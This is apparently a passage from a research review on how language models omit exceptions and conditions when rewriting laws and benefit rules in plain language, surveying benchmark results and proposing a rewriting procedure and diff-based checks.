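Le (2026), in *From Benchmarking to Reasoning*, gave four models 60 articles of Vietnamese law, 20 each from the Penal Code, the Civil Code and the Land Law. The selection favoured difficult articles, including ones with several exceptions and conditions. The prompt asked each model to explain the article simply for a layperson and add a practical example. Each model did this twice per article.

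Two law students from a team of five checked every explanation for nine types of error. Their agreement before discussion was 0.72 (kappa). Le did not sort the errors by their effect on scope, so the last column of the table is inferred from the definitions.

| Error | GPT-4o | Claude 3 Opus | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Grok-1 | Total | Likely effect on scope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exception or limitation omitted | 22 | 19 | 23 | 21 | 85 | Widens the main rule |
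| Core element omitted | 31 | 28 | 21 | 0 | 80 | Widens if the element is a condition, narrows if it is a right |
| Oversimplification | 48 | 22 | 3 | 0 | 73 | Either direction |
| Legal term misinterpreted | 23 | 41 | 34 | 0 | 98 | Either direction |
| Content from a referenced article missing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Often widens |
| Fabricated content | 11 | 23 | 9 | 28 | 71 | None (invention) |
| Contradiction within the response | 0 | 11 | 9 | 0 | 20 | Unclear |
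| Irrelevant example | 4 | 13 | 18 | 22 | 57 | None |
| Example with a wrong legal conclusion | 29 | 39 | 24 | 18 | 110 | Depends on the example |
| All errors | 168 | 196 | 141 | 89 | 594 | |

Omitted exceptions are the strongest evidence of scope expansion, at about 18 per 100 explanations. Together with omitted core elements and oversimplification, they account for 238 errors, or 40 percent of all errors, but some of these will have narrowed a rule.

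Le names incorrect examples and misinterpretation as the most common failures and concludes that models struggle mainly with legal reasoning, not summarising. That ranking depends on how the errors are grouped. Combined, the two kinds of omission account for 165 errors, more than any other type. Another 167 errors concern the examples, which a plain rewrite of a statute wouldn't usually contain.

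The four models omitted about the same number of exceptions, though they differed greatly in most other kinds of error. Grok-1, which Le considers the safest, omitted no core elements, misinterpreted no terms and oversimplified nothing, but it still dropped 21 exceptions. An agency choosing among these models could not have avoided the problem by picking the one with the fewest errors.

A higher accuracy score did not always mean fewer errors either. The same students rated each explanation's legal accuracy from 1 to 5, with 70 percent of the score based on whether it preserved the core rule and included all essential conditions. Claude 3 Opus had the highest average, 4.71, but also the most errors. Grok-1 averaged 4.39 and had fewer than half as many errors.

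The row of zeros for referenced articles is hard to believe, given how often statutes refer to each other. The prompt contained only the article being explained, and the students may have judged the explanations against that text alone. If so, they could not have detected a limit that another article imposed. The models are also old, all from 2024 or earlier, and the annotators were students rather than practising lawyers.

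### What the SIMPLE-LAW scores can show

In *Decode the Law*, Rabbani, Roy and colleagues (2026) compiled SIMPLE-LAW, a much larger dataset that pairs more than 6,000 legal passages with simpler versions. They tested versions of Mistral, LLaMA 3.2, Gemma and Qwen 2.5, either prompting them with instructions and examples or fine-tuning them, which means training them further on the task. The fine-tuned models did significantly better on both simplification quality and factual consistency, but these scores don't count the limits a rewrite keeps or drops.

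Three of the four scores compare wording or meaning. ROUGE counts the words and phrases that a model's version shares with the reference version. BERTScore compares numerical representations of the words in the two versions. SARI also uses the original passage, and gives a higher score when a model keeps, adds and deletes the same words as the reference does. Suppose a model shortens "An eligible employee may take leave within 12 months of the birth" by deleting "eligible". Eleven of the 12 words remain, so a measure of overlap will barely change. If the reference also lacks "eligible", deleting it will improve the score.

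The fourth score measures hallucination, or content that the source does not support. It could catch some widened claims, depending on whether the detector counts a missing condition as unsupported content or flags only new facts. The results therefore support fine-tuning for getting closer to the reference simplifications, but they don't show how many exceptions or deadlines either group of models lost. *JUDGEBERT* (2025) addresses that question more directly by assessing whether one French legal sentence preserves the meaning of another.

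### Accurate but incomplete summaries of benefit rules

Digital Government Hub's *AI-Powered Rules as Code* describes experiments that a Georgetown University team ran in 2024 and early 2025. The experiments used two US programs, SNAP, which helps people on low incomes buy food, and Medicaid, which covers their health care.

In one experiment, the team connected GPT-4o to state policy manuals through software that finds relevant passages and adds them to the prompt. They ran 19 prompts for each of six states in each program and got 228 responses. Some prompts asked for a plain-language summary or a list of eligibility criteria. Others described a person and asked what would determine whether they qualified.

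Two raters, who were not experts in the states' policies, scored the responses from 1 to 5 for accuracy, completeness and relevance. A 5 for accuracy meant everything in the response was correct, and a 3 for completeness meant the response contained about half of what the prompt asked for.

Accuracy scores averaged 4.4 for SNAP and 4.6 for Medicaid across states, but completeness scores averaged only 2.4 and 2.6. In Michigan, 79 percent of the SNAP responses scored 4 or 5 for accuracy, but none scored that high for completeness.

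A low completeness score may mean that a response widened the rule's scope, if the missing item is a condition. Leaving out an alternative way to qualify narrows the scope, and the rubric did not distinguish between the two. The team reports that responses often lacked crucial details about eligibility but included administrative matters such as application timelines.

One prompt asked for a summary of Pennsylvania's SNAP policy and told the model not to skip any important details. Raters gave the response 1 for completeness but 5, the top mark, for accuracy, even though it listed "noncitizens" as an example of ineligible or disqualified household members. A reader could easily take this to exclude all noncitizens, although some qualify for SNAP.

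GPT-4o made the opposite error when asked who was eligible for SNAP in Georgia. It listed an age range of 53 to 59 and voluntary enrolment in a work program among the criteria. It seems to have applied one group's conditions to the whole program. A 30-year-old with no income would conclude that she could not apply. The response scored 1 on all three measures.

Some omissions were unavoidable, because certain prompts asked for no more than 500 words and Pennsylvania's SNAP handbook has 553 pages. The software may also have failed to retrieve the relevant passages. A model rewriting a single paragraph has neither problem, so these scores are a poor estimate of how often it would drop a condition.

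### Limits lost on the way to code

In another experiment, the team gave GPT-4o an excerpt from Georgia's SNAP manual and asked it to write a program that decides whether an applicant must register for work. They had checked that the excerpt contained all the necessary rules, so if the program left any out, the cause could not be a failure to retrieve them.

In one version of the experiment, GPT-4o summarised the excerpt, turned the summary into pseudocode (an outline of a program in ordinary language), and translated that into Python. The summary said that people aged 51 to 59 had to register but omitted that they could be exempt if they were medically unfit or cared for a child under six, so the duty covered too many people. The pseudocode then exempted every caretaker without checking whether they cared for a child under six or someone incapacitated, so the duty missed people it should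 have covered. The Python program did not run. A single detailed prompt worked better, but the resulting program was still only partly correct.

GPT-4o did much better when the team gave it a form with a labeled field for each rule, such as the income limit for a household of a given size. When it was also given passages from the manuals, it filled in nearly every value correctly for Georgia, Pennsylvania and Texas. Without them, it got every income and asset limit wrong. The form made the task easier because people had already decided which rules to include.

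A newer model also omitted conditions when converting law into rules. In *Can Legislation Be Made Machine-Readable in PROLEG?* (2026), legal experts reviewed the output of a customised ChatGPT-5 for Article 6 of the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law. The article sets out when organisations may process personal data. The model's rules required that people give consent freely and be able to withdraw it, but omitted the condition that consent be distinguishable from other statements and in clear language. A company could satisfy the model's rules with consent buried in its terms of service. The experts described the types of error but did not count them.

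A rewrite can also change whether a rule permits or requires something. In an example from *Toward Robust Legal Text Formalization into Defeasible Deontic Logic using LLMs* (2025), a model turned a permission to close a consumer's complaint into an obligation to close it. This error appeared with an early prompt but not with later ones.

*From Statute to Control Flow* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "silent scope omission" for cases in which a model applies a general rule but drops an exception nested inside it. The paper's benchmark, NormBench, contains 2,290 provisions from Chinese laws and policies, US tax law, the GDPR and corporate policies. For each provision, it records the exceptions, the exact words that create them and the part of the rule they limit.

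The models tested, which included GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, did much worse on exceptions to exceptions, even when text length was held constant. The small-worksite exclusion in the US leave law has a similar structure. Models often found the right words but attached them to the wrong part of the rule.

Of these tests, NormBench comes closest to measuring scope clause by clause. But it doesn't measure rewriting, and a model that cannot map an exception correctly might still copy it correctly into plain language. Chen and colleagues also favoured provisions with explicit exceptions, so their results would not give a typical error rate for ordinary legal text.

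### Why answering questions is a different task

Current models still make many errors when they answer questions about SNAP. Vals AI's *Public Benefits Bench* (2026) has 459 scenarios and 2,931 criteria for a reliable answer, which SNAP policy experts validated. Its published scores come from 230 of the scenarios. The models can search the web and ask follow-up questions of another model that plays the client. On 12 October 2026, Claude Opus 5 ranked first, meeting 76.9 percent of the criteria, and GPT-6 Sol met 56.6 percent.

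The breakdown by topic covers 12 earlier models. On average, they met 55 percent of the criteria for questions about income, 55 percent for household composition and 60 percent for work requirements. They did worse when a question combined several rules, such as household composition, deductions and a state's income threshold. Performance on deadlines is harder to assess because few questions covered them. The models met 86 percent of the criteria on certification periods (how long a household keeps its benefits before renewing) across two questions, and 59 percent on the removal of unused benefits across four.

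A model's answer can miss a criterion without widening a rule. In one scenario, a client in Missouri asks how long unused benefits stay on her card after she stops being eligible. According to the scenario's notes, Missouri removes benefits 274 days after issuing them, however often she uses the card. The tested model could not establish whether Missouri used this method or another that federal rules allow, under which any purchase restarts the waiting period. Its answer included this uncertainty and advised her to spend each deposit within nine months. The answer met only three of the five criteria, but a client who followed the advice would not lose her money. If the answer had confidently described the other method, she might have made a small purchase every few months and expected to keep the rest of her balance.

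The scores are also approximate because a model, Claude Opus 4.7, does the grading. In a test on 124 criteria, it agreed with the experts about 81 percent of the time.

A good answer to one person can leave out limits that do not affect them. Someone who has said that she is 70 and retired does not need the rules for students. A public leaflet has to include the limits for everyone who may rely on it. Follow-up questions, which a leaflet's writer cannot ask each reader, raised the average benchmark score from 28 to 53 percent without web search.

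Answering is harder than rewriting in other ways, because a model that rewrites a rule already has the source. To answer a question, it has to find the right rule, which may have changed recently or depend on a local procedure that the state doesn't publish online. A model's score on this benchmark could therefore be higher or lower than the share of limits it would keep in a rewrite.

*Cross-Lingual Legal QA for Vietnamese Labour Law* (2026) comes closer to measuring omissions in legal answers, using checks for missing exceptions and incomplete answers that draw on Le's error types. Hariri and Ho (2025), in *AI for Statutory Simplification*, measured general accuracy on a large collection of US state statutes and regulations. They found that models help with preliminary research but fall far short of the accuracy promised for fully automated simplification of regulations.

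### Public use and published mistakes

Some US states are already introducing these tools. Axios' *States are embracing AI to help manage safety-net programs* describes chatbots that answer questions about Medicaid eligibility. Florida legislators included an AI system for checking SNAP eligibility in the state's 2027 budget, and New Hampshire is working with Google's Gemini on the first stage of unemployment claims. Advocates interviewed for the article saw little evidence of safeguards.

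The main harm that Axios reports came from an algorithm that Arkansas used to determine home-care benefits under Medicaid, not from a system that rewrote rules for the public. A lawyer who successfully sued the state says the algorithm reduced the home-care hours of thousands of residents.

The Kalamazoo personnel manual, published by a public body, misstated who qualifies. It predates large language models, but the employee's grounds for holding his employer to it would be the same if a model had written it.

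### A count of limits kept and lost

The legal evidence is weaker than the clinical evidence in most respects. Much of it comes from tasks other than rewriting, such as answering questions or writing code. The Vietnamese study had no human-written explanations for comparison, so it cannot show whether a government lawyer would have dropped fewer exceptions. But it counted omitted exceptions directly, which Peters and Chin-Yee did not do.

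The legal studies, like the clinical ones, don't report how many limits were kept and lost in each clause. We therefore can't calculate an omission rate from the 85 exceptions omitted in the Vietnam study. If every article had one exception, the models had 480 chances to omit one, and the rate was 18 percent. If every article had three, they had 1,440 chances, and the rate was 6 percent, assuming the students counted each lost exception separately.

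The *Legal-Clearway-Simplification-Dataset*, hosted on the Indian government platform AIKosh, has the right structure for counting how often rewrites change scope. It pairs 12 passages with plain-language explanations and lists the facts that each explanation must preserve, including deadlines, exemptions and penalties. Seven passages paraphrase provisions of India's Right to Information Act 2005, and five are synthetic. Twelve passages are too few to estimate a rate, but a larger set could use the same format.

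A larger count would also need a rule for handling defined terms such as "eligible employees". Reviewers could record each limit as stated in full, kept only through a defined term, changed, or lost, and note separately whether the change widened or narrowed the scope.

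## Why models widen scope, and which ways of rewriting reduce it

The studies of clinical and legal rewriting mostly recorded errors without testing what caused them. Peters and Chin-Yee did vary the prompt and the temperature, and both affected how often models drew broad conclusions, but this doesn't explain why a model drops a particular condition.

Models may widen scope for six reasons. Experiments on related tasks give some support to three: pressure to write short, plain text; a tendency to treat generics as broad claims; and errors that build up over repeated edits. A fourth is clear without an experiment, since a model can miss a limit in a section it never received. The last two are still guesses. Training on human preferences may favour sweeping wording, and models may replace the source's version of a rule with a better-known one.

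### Short sentences and simple words

Public bodies and hospitals often set a reading level or a maximum sentence length for what they publish. Conditions are the easiest thing to cut, because a sentence stays grammatical without them. This 51-word sentence covers leave after a birth for private-sector staff under the Family and Medical Leave Act:

> An employee with at least 12 months of service and 1,250 hours in the past year, whose employer has at least 50 employees within 75 miles, may take up to 12 workweeks of unpaid leave in any 12-month period to care for a new child, until 12 months after the birth.

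The grammar needs only five of those words: "An employee may take leave". To get below 20 words, a writer would probably keep the topic and the main benefit:

> Employees may take up to 12 weeks of unpaid leave a year to care for a new child.

The 18-word version reads well, but it omits the length of service, the hours, the size of the employer and the deadline, so it now covers someone hired last month and the parent of a 14-month-old.

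A limit on sentence length doesn't force anyone to make these cuts. Seven short sentences can keep every condition:

> To take leave for a new baby, you must meet three conditions. You have worked for your employer for at least 12 months. You worked at least 1,250 hours for that employer in the last 12 months. Your employer has at least 50 employees within 75 miles of your worksite. You can take up to 12 weeks off in any 12-month period. Your employer does not have to pay you. The right ends 12 months after the birth.

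No sentence in this version has more than 14 words, but the total has grown from 51 words to 78. A cap on total length would rule this version out, so it is a more dangerous target than a cap on sentence length. The simplified German hospital letters that kept the dosages also grew, to about three times the length of the originals.

Some simplification software favors shorter sentences. *Writerslogic at the CLEF 2026 SimpleText Track* (Condrey, 2026) describes a system for simplifying sentences from Cochrane reviews, which pool the results of medical studies. A model writes five versions of each sentence, and a formula picks one. A quarter of the score depends on length, with full marks for versions between 55 and 85 percent as long as the source. Condrey chose this range to match Cochrane's own plain-language summaries, so human editors shorten too. The seven sentences above are about 150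 percent as long as their sources, so they would lose marks. The largest part of the score, 40 percent, is for keeping the source's words, which should protect some limits. Condrey also prompts the model to delete bracketed statistics such as confidence intervals, which show how uncertain a result is. The paper doesn't report how many limits were lost.

There is experimental evidence that instructions about style can reduce the content of a model's answers. Baghaei Potraghloo, Azizi and colleagues (2026), in *One Token Away from Collapse*, gave two small open models 40 questions that called for a full explanation, with and without an instruction to use plain language. GPT-4o compared the answers in pairs and rated the plain-language answers 33 percent less comprehensive for Llama-3.1-8B and 50 percent less for Qwen-2.5-7B. The researchers consider this result partly confounded, but a request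 for a professional tone, which restricted neither vocabulary nor depth, also lowered the ratings, by 13 and 20 percent.

They also tried odder instructions, such as banning commas or the word "the". In 192 pairs of answers, the restricted answers kept only half of the factual claims in the unrestricted ones.

Much of the loss was avoidable. Llama's text was 49 percent as long as its unrestricted answer when it answered under a ban from the start, and 96 percent as long when it answered freely and then rewrote that answer under the ban. For Qwen, the figure rose from 13 to 59 percent. These figures measure length, not content, and the rewriting prompt also asked the model to stay comprehensive.

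For a leaflet, this suggests writing a complete version first and then simplifying its wording, with a target for each sentence rather than for the whole text. But the experiment used questions with no source document, so it can't show whether models drop conditions before other content.

### Treating generics as broad claims

A model could widen a claim through generic statements in two ways. It may rewrite a generic statement in the source, such as "statins reduce heart attacks", as a claim about all patients. It may also replace a qualified finding with a generic statement because it treats the two as equally sound.

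Work on the first route predates today's chatbots. For *Exceptions, Instantiations, and Overgeneralization*, Allaway, Bhagavatula and colleagues (2024) built a dataset of about 17,000 generics, such as "birds can fly", with some 370,000 examples and exceptions, such as sparrows and penguins. They found that language models, like people, tend to treat generics as statements about "all", and that models sometimes reason poorly about exceptions.

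Cilleruelo Calderón and colleagues measured this in three Mistral models without asking them questions. They put "all", "most" and "some" in front of generics from web pages and Reddit comments, and recorded which word gave the rest of the sentence the highest probability. "All" and "most" each came first about 40 percent of the time, and "some" about 18 percent. The 40 percent for "all" isn't an error rate, because some generics have no exceptions, such as "Omnivores eat both plants and animals", which is true by definition.

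Another test shows how hard it is to establish what a model takes a generic to mean. Leidinger, van Rooij and Shutova (2024), in *Are LLMs classical or nonmonotonic reasoners?*, took generics that seven open models had accepted, such as "Birds fly", and asked about them again after mentioning an exception ("Penguins don't fly"). Agreement fell significantly for every model, whereas people generally keep believing a generic despite exceptions. Agreement also fell after a supporting example ("Owls fly") and after an irrelevant remark about hoes. The drop after an exception could mean that the models had read "Birds fly" as "All birds fly", but they may simply have changed their answers because they were asked again.

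*Generics in science communication* compares models with people more directly. The researchers surveyed 192 laypeople and 240 people with graduate or professional degrees, mostly in psychology or biomedicine. They put the same questions to ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1 50 times each, and counted each run as a participant. The survey used 18 research conclusions, each in a generic, a past-tense and a hedged version ("might" or "the study suggests that"). Participants rated on five-point scales how credible each conclusion was and how widely it applied, from "only to the people studied" to "all people".

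The researchers had predicted that laypeople would read the conclusions more broadly than the models did, but the models read them more broadly. The table shows how far each group's ratings of generics were above or below laypeople's.

| Group | How widely the claim applies | How credible it is |
|---|---|---|
| Psychologists | −0.32 | −0.22 |
| Biomedical researchers | −0.48 | −0.24 |
| ChatGPT-5 | +0.25 | +1.05 |
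| DeepSeek-V3.1 | +0.53 | +0.69 |

So the specialists who write such sentences read them most narrowly, and the models read them most broadly. The gap between the models and laypeople was even wider for past-tense conclusions, at about 0.45 points for ChatGPT-5 and 0.81 for DeepSeek, based on the paper's coefficients. The past tense may therefore have little effect on a model, even when a researcher meant it as a limit.

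The study measured ratings of single sentences, not rewrites, and its results are correlational. A model that rates generics as broad won't necessarily write them. DeepSeek-V3.1 gave the broadest ratings, but when asked for the best way to report a finding, it chose a bare generic in only 2 of 50 runs. However, an earlier DeepSeek model often produced broad conclusions in Peters and Chin-Yee's test, so a model's stated preference may not reliably predict what it writes.

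A writer can counter this by making the quantifier explicit before the model starts. For example, the writer can replace "patients improved" with "62 of the 100 patients in the trial improved", if those are the numbers, and tell the model to keep the group and the count. Relying on the past tense would be less effective, because laypeople in the survey also read past-tense conclusions more broadly than the specialists did. The extra detail need not make a text less convincing, since participants overall rated past-tense conclusions slightly more credible than generics.

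### Training on what people prefer

After a model has learned to predict text, developers usually train it further on people's judgements of which of two answers is better. If the judges prefer confident answers that seem useful to everyone, the model will learn to write sentences like "this treatment works" instead of "this treatment worked for some adults over 26 weeks".

ChatGPT-5's choices in the survey are consistent with this idea. When asked how to report a statistically significant result of medium size, it picked "XYZ is an effective treatment" in 26 of 50 runs. Its explanations often described the wording as confident and "easiest for non-expert audiences to interpret and use". But a model's explanation of its choice is weak evidence about how training produced that choice.

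The human answers count against the idea. Only 6 percent of the people who expressed a preference chose the generic, and 64 percent chose "This study suggests that XYZ is an effective treatment". If the people who judge answers for developers shared this preference, their judgements would discourage generics. But they may not share it, because someone comparing two chatbot answers may want help with a problem and care less about how to report a study.

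Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues come closer to testing this, because they ran their word and punctuation bans on models before and after the further training. Under the bans, ratings of Qwen's answers rose by 7 percent before that training and fell by 48 percent after it. Llama's ratings fell by 8 percent before and 26 percent after. Something in the further training evidently made the models drop content when an instruction restricted their wording. But that training also includes worked examples of good answers, and the experiment doesn't separate the effect of those examples from the effect of human preferences. It also didn't measure whether the shorter answers made broader claims.

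The explanation is conjecture until someone has the same model rewrite the same rules before and after preference training and counts the limits in each version. If it is right, an editor who picks the draft that reads best is making the same kind of judgement that preference training relies on, and will tend to pick one with fewer conditions. It is safer to discard every draft that has lost a limit, then compare the rest for style.

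### The familiar version of a rule

The popular version of a well-known rule appears far more often in a model's training data than any local variant, so a model rewriting the variant may produce the popular version instead. Suppose an employer offers extra parental leave to staff with 24 months of service. The federal leave law requires 12 months, and thousands of web pages repeat that figure. A rewrite that says "after 12 months" would promise the extra leave to everyone in their second year of work.

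This explanation is conjecture too. DeepSeek-V3.1 often cited established knowledge when it rated research conclusions, which shows that a model can draw on more than the sentence it is given, but it wasn't rewriting anything. The explanation also predicts that models will narrow scope as well as widen it. If the employer had required only six months, the familiar "12 months" would have narrowed the offer.

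Anyone can test a model for this by changing 1,250 hours to 1,430 in a copy of the leave rule and asking several times for a plain-language version. If 1,250 appears in any of the versions, the model has used the figure it learned in training. The test works for any well-known number, such as a standard dose or a tax threshold.

The countermeasure is to list in the prompt how the text differs from the usual rule. Copying numbers unchanged also helps, but it won't protect limits expressed in words, such as a local policy covering grandparents but not siblings.

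### Limits outside the passage

A model given only section 2612(a)(1) of the leave law receives the phrase "an eligible employee" but not the tests that define eligibility. If it then writes "employees", nothing in the prompt shows which employees the change wrongly includes. The model's training data may have included the definition from a famous statute, but for a company handbook or a hospital's own protocol, the prompt is the model's only source.

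In the Georgetown experiments on benefit rules, GPT-4o filled in income and asset limits reliably only when it was given passages from the state manuals. But it still left out exemptions when it summarized a Georgia excerpt that contained every rule it needed.

The writer should give the model the definitions and sections that the passage refers to, and still check that the rewrite has used them. Limits in sections that the passage doesn't mention are harder to find. For these, the writer needs a register of limits, which is a table listing every limit that applies to the passage and where it appears.

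### What repeated editing does

People rarely accept a model's first draft. They ask for a friendlier tone, then a shorter introduction, then bullet points, and the model usually edits its latest version each time. Once a draft has lost a condition, a model editing that draft can restore it only from memory.

Small losses could add up quickly over repeated rewrites. Suppose a passage has eight limits and each rewrite has a 0.95 probability of keeping any one of them. The probability that all eight survive is 0.95⁸, or about 66 percent, after one rewrite, and 0.95⁴⁰, or about 13 percent, after five rewrites that each start from the previous draft. The 0.95 is invented, and the calculation assumes that errors are independent, which real errors are not.

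Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, measured how errors build up when 19 models edit documents. Their benchmark, DELEGATE-52, has 310 sets of real documents and editing tasks from 52 fields, including accounting, recipes, music notation and Python code. Each task has two instructions, and the second undoes the first, so a perfect editor would end up with the original document. In one task, the model splits an organisation's accounts into a file for each type of expense, then merges the files back into one list in date order.

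The team ran ten such pairs in a row on each document, or 20 interactions. Each interaction was a fresh session with no memory of the earlier ones. A program written for each field compared the result with the original. The recipe program, for example, checked ingredients, quantities, steps and tips, and ignored harmless changes such as writing 200 g as 0.2 kg.

The table gives the scores of seven models, where 100 means the original content came back intact. The last column gives scores from a repeat of the test in which four of the models could also read and write files and run code.

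| Model | After 2 interactions | After 20 | After 20, with tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 80.9 | – |
| Claude 4.6 Opus | 94.2 | 73.1 | – |
| GPT 5.4 | 94.3 | 71.5 | 68.3 |
| GPT 5.2 | 92.7 | 66.1 | 63.4 |
| GPT 5.1 | 90.8 | 60.5 | 52.1 |
| GPT 4.1 | 88.9 | 49.5 | 40.4 |
| GPT-4o | 45.6 | 14.7 | – |

The best three models lost an average of about 25 percent of the content, and the average loss across all 19 was about half. Python was the only field in which most models scored at least 98 after 20 interactions. Newer models did much better than older ones. GPT-4o, which several of the clinical and legal studies used, was among the worst.

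Tools made the results about 6 points worse on average. A model with tools can change one line and leave the rest alone, but the models still often wrote out whole files. Laban and colleagues note that their tool setup was basic, so a better one might help.

Models typically completed several pairs of edits almost perfectly, then lost 10 points or more in a single pair. These drops accounted for at least 80 percent of every model's total loss, and even Gemini 3.1 Pro had at least one in 38 percent of its runs. An editor who finds the first two drafts faithful therefore can't assume that the third will be.

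Laban and colleagues also separated deletion from distortion in the 38 fields where counting items made sense. Missing content made up 70 to 73 percent of the loss for the weakest models, GPT-4o and GPT 5 Nano, but 22 to 27 percent for Claude 4.6 Opus and Sonnet, where the rest of the loss was content that was still there but wrong. A second analysis, which sorted individual failures by type, found a smaller difference, with deletions making up 28 percent of failures for Claude 4.6 Opus and 43 percent for GPT-4o. Looking for missing conditions won't be enough with a strong model, because a condition may still be there with a different number in it.

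Unlike the edits in these tasks, a plain-language rewrite cannot be reversed. No instruction could recover "1,250 hours" from a leaflet that says "regular staff". The benchmark requires edits that can be reversed exactly, which excludes most rewriting for style, so its 25 percent is not an estimate of how many limits a paraphrase would lose.

The rate for paraphrase could be higher or lower. When paraphrasing, the model can change the wording, which creates more chances for error, and in single pairs of edits GPT 5.2 did worse on ordinary prose than on repetitive, structured files. But rewording a paragraph is a more local task than reorganising a set of accounts, and GPT 5.2 did better on local edits. A leaflet also seldom goes through 20 rounds of editing. The result supports the general point that errors accumulate when each edit starts from the last output, but it doesn't show how large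 the effect would be for leaflets.

An editor can counter this by having the model write each new version from the source. In the invented example, a fifth draft made from the source has a 66 percent chance of keeping all eight limits, the same as the first draft. To keep earlier improvements, the editor can save a list of requests ("friendlier tone", "bullet points") and give the model all of them with the original text.

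### A procedure for rewriting

These countermeasures combine into six steps. None of the experiments above tested the whole procedure, and the evidence for the individual steps varies.

1. Supply the definitions. The prompt should contain the passage, the definitions of its terms and the sections it refers to, but not the whole statute or manual. The Georgetown results support giving the model the text. Laban and colleagues' results support leaving out the rest: after 20 interactions, four GPT models scored 3 to 8 points higher when the prompt contained no irrelevant documents.

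2. List the limits before rewriting. A person should write the list or check it, because a model may overlook the same condition in the list and in the rewrite. The evidence is indirect: in the Georgetown experiments, GPT-4o did much better with a form on which people had already named each rule.

3. Name each limit in the instruction. This step rests on reasoning, because the accuracy prompt in Peters and Chin-Yee's test didn't name any limits. The NHS medicines study offers a backhanded reason for hope, since GPT-4 seems to have obeyed the mistaken instruction to remove the sizes of infusion bags. A model that follows a specific instruction to remove something may also follow one to keep it.

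4. Keep numbers and defined terms fixed. This also rests on reasoning. The model copies each figure with its unit and uses the same term throughout, so that "eligible employee" doesn't become "staff" in the next paragraph. A fixed term is no help to readers who don't know its meaning, so the rewrite should explain it where it first appears.

5. Edit clause by clause. Three findings support this to some degree. Physicians rated the simplified hospital letters as complete more often when GPT-4o had worked section by section, though the difference was not quite significant. In DELEGATE-52, each extra 1,000 tokens (word fragments) of document cost GPT 5.4 about 0.7 points after two interactions and 3.6 after 20. GPT 5.2 averaged 94 on tasks with one kind of operation and 83 on tasks with five. The danger is that a clause loses touch with a limit in another clause, so the list from step 2 should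 go into every prompt.

6. Restart from the source. The fall in scores between 2 and 20 interactions supports this indirectly. Laban and colleagues did not compare it with a series of fresh starts.

Steps 5 and 6 conflict little with the earlier advice to write a complete version first and simplify it afterwards, as long as the prompt for the second stage includes the source and the list of limits as well as the draft. Any conflict arises because the second stage works from a draft.

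For leave after a birth, the instruction might read:

> Rewrite this passage for employees of private companies. Keep all of these limits: at least 12 months with the employer; at least 1,250 hours in the previous 12 months; at least 50 employees within 75 miles; no more than 12 workweeks in any 12-month period; unpaid; ends 12 months after the birth. Copy every number and unit exactly. Keep sentences under 20 words by splitting them, not by leaving out a condition. The text may be longer than the original. If you cannot fit a limit in, list it at the end.

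The last sentence lets the model report the limits it drops instead of omitting them silently, but the model may not report every one, so an empty list doesn't prove that the text is complete.

An office that publishes many leaflets could test steps 2 and 3 on its own documents. The same model would rewrite 20 passages twice, once with a plain request and once with a request that names the limits. Someone who doesn't know which request produced which version would then count the limits that remain in each.

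## Comparing source and rewrite: text diffs and clause-by-clause tables

To count the limits that survive a rewrite, a checker can start with software that marks the differences between the two texts. This works well after light editing. After a full paraphrase, the software marks so many words that the checker can easily miss the loss of an important one, so they also need to compare scope on its own.

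### How a word-level diff works

A diff lists the deletions and insertions that turn one text into another. The original Unix program, from 1974, compares files line by line, and a word-level diff compares them word by word. Most such programs look for the longest common subsequence, the longest series of words that both texts contain in the same order, even if other words come between them. Source words outside this series are deletions, and rewrite words outside it are insertions.

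The program finds the series by comparing longer and longer openings of the two texts. L(i, j) is the length of the longest common subsequence of the first *i* words of the source and the first *j* words of the rewrite. L is 0 if either opening is empty. If word *i* of the source matches word *j* of the rewrite, L(i, j) = L(i−1, j−1) + 1. Otherwise, L(i, j) is the larger of L(i−1, j) and L(i, j−1).

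The table shows the values of L for the source "An eligible employee may take leave" and the rewrite "An employee can take leave".

| | an | employee | can | take | leave |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **an** | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **eligible** | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **employee** | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| **may** | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| **take** | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| **leave** | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

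The 4 in the bottom right corner is the length of the series "an employee take leave", which the program recovers by working back through the table. The source has six words, so the diff deletes two, "eligible" and "may". The rewrite has five, so the diff inserts one, "can". The diff marks both changes the same way, although replacing "may" with "can" is harmless here and dropping "eligible" is not.

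### A diff of the leave law

The following passage condenses the leave law's rules on new children and sick relatives:

> Subject to section 2613, an eligible employee shall be entitled to a total of 12 workweeks of leave in any 12-month period to care for a new child, or for a spouse, child or parent with a serious health condition. Leave for a new child ends 12 months after the birth or placement.

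Suppose an editor changes only "an eligible employee shall be entitled" to "an employee is entitled". In the whole passage, the diff marks "eligible", "shall" and "be" as deleted and "is" as inserted. Anyone who looks at these four marks will see that "eligible" is gone.

The flawed rewrite is "Employees can take 12 weeks of leave each year to care for a new child or a sick family member." Apart from capitals and punctuation, its longest common subsequence with the passage has 11 words, mostly uninformative ones like "of", "to" and "a". The diff deletes 42 of the passage's 53 words and inserts 9, so "eligible" is now one of 51 marked words.

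A rewrite that keeps every limit in the passage gets almost as many marks:

> Eligible employees can take up to 12 weeks off in any 12-month period. The time is for a new child, or for a husband, wife, child or parent with a serious health condition. An employer may ask for proof of the illness. Leave for a new child stops on the first birthday, or one year after placement.

The diff for this version marks 50 words (23 deletions and 27 insertions). It shows fewer deletions than the diff for the flawed rewrite, partly because this version is nearly three times as long. An editor couldn't tell from the amount of markup which version was safe to publish.

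Even so, when the exact wording matters, a diff is more reliable than asking a chatbot what changed. *AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) gave 14 models an original text and a copy with about a tenth of its lines removed, and asked them to list the missing lines. The texts were poems, number sequences and changes to computer code. Models were graded by F1 score, which falls when a model misses a removed line or lists one that is still there. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, averaged 71.2 out of 100, and GPT-4o averaged 42.0.

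An ordinary diff would solve this task almost perfectly, because the remaining lines are unchanged. The models also did worse when fewer lines were missing, which is a problem for an editor looking for a single lost condition. These models are from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

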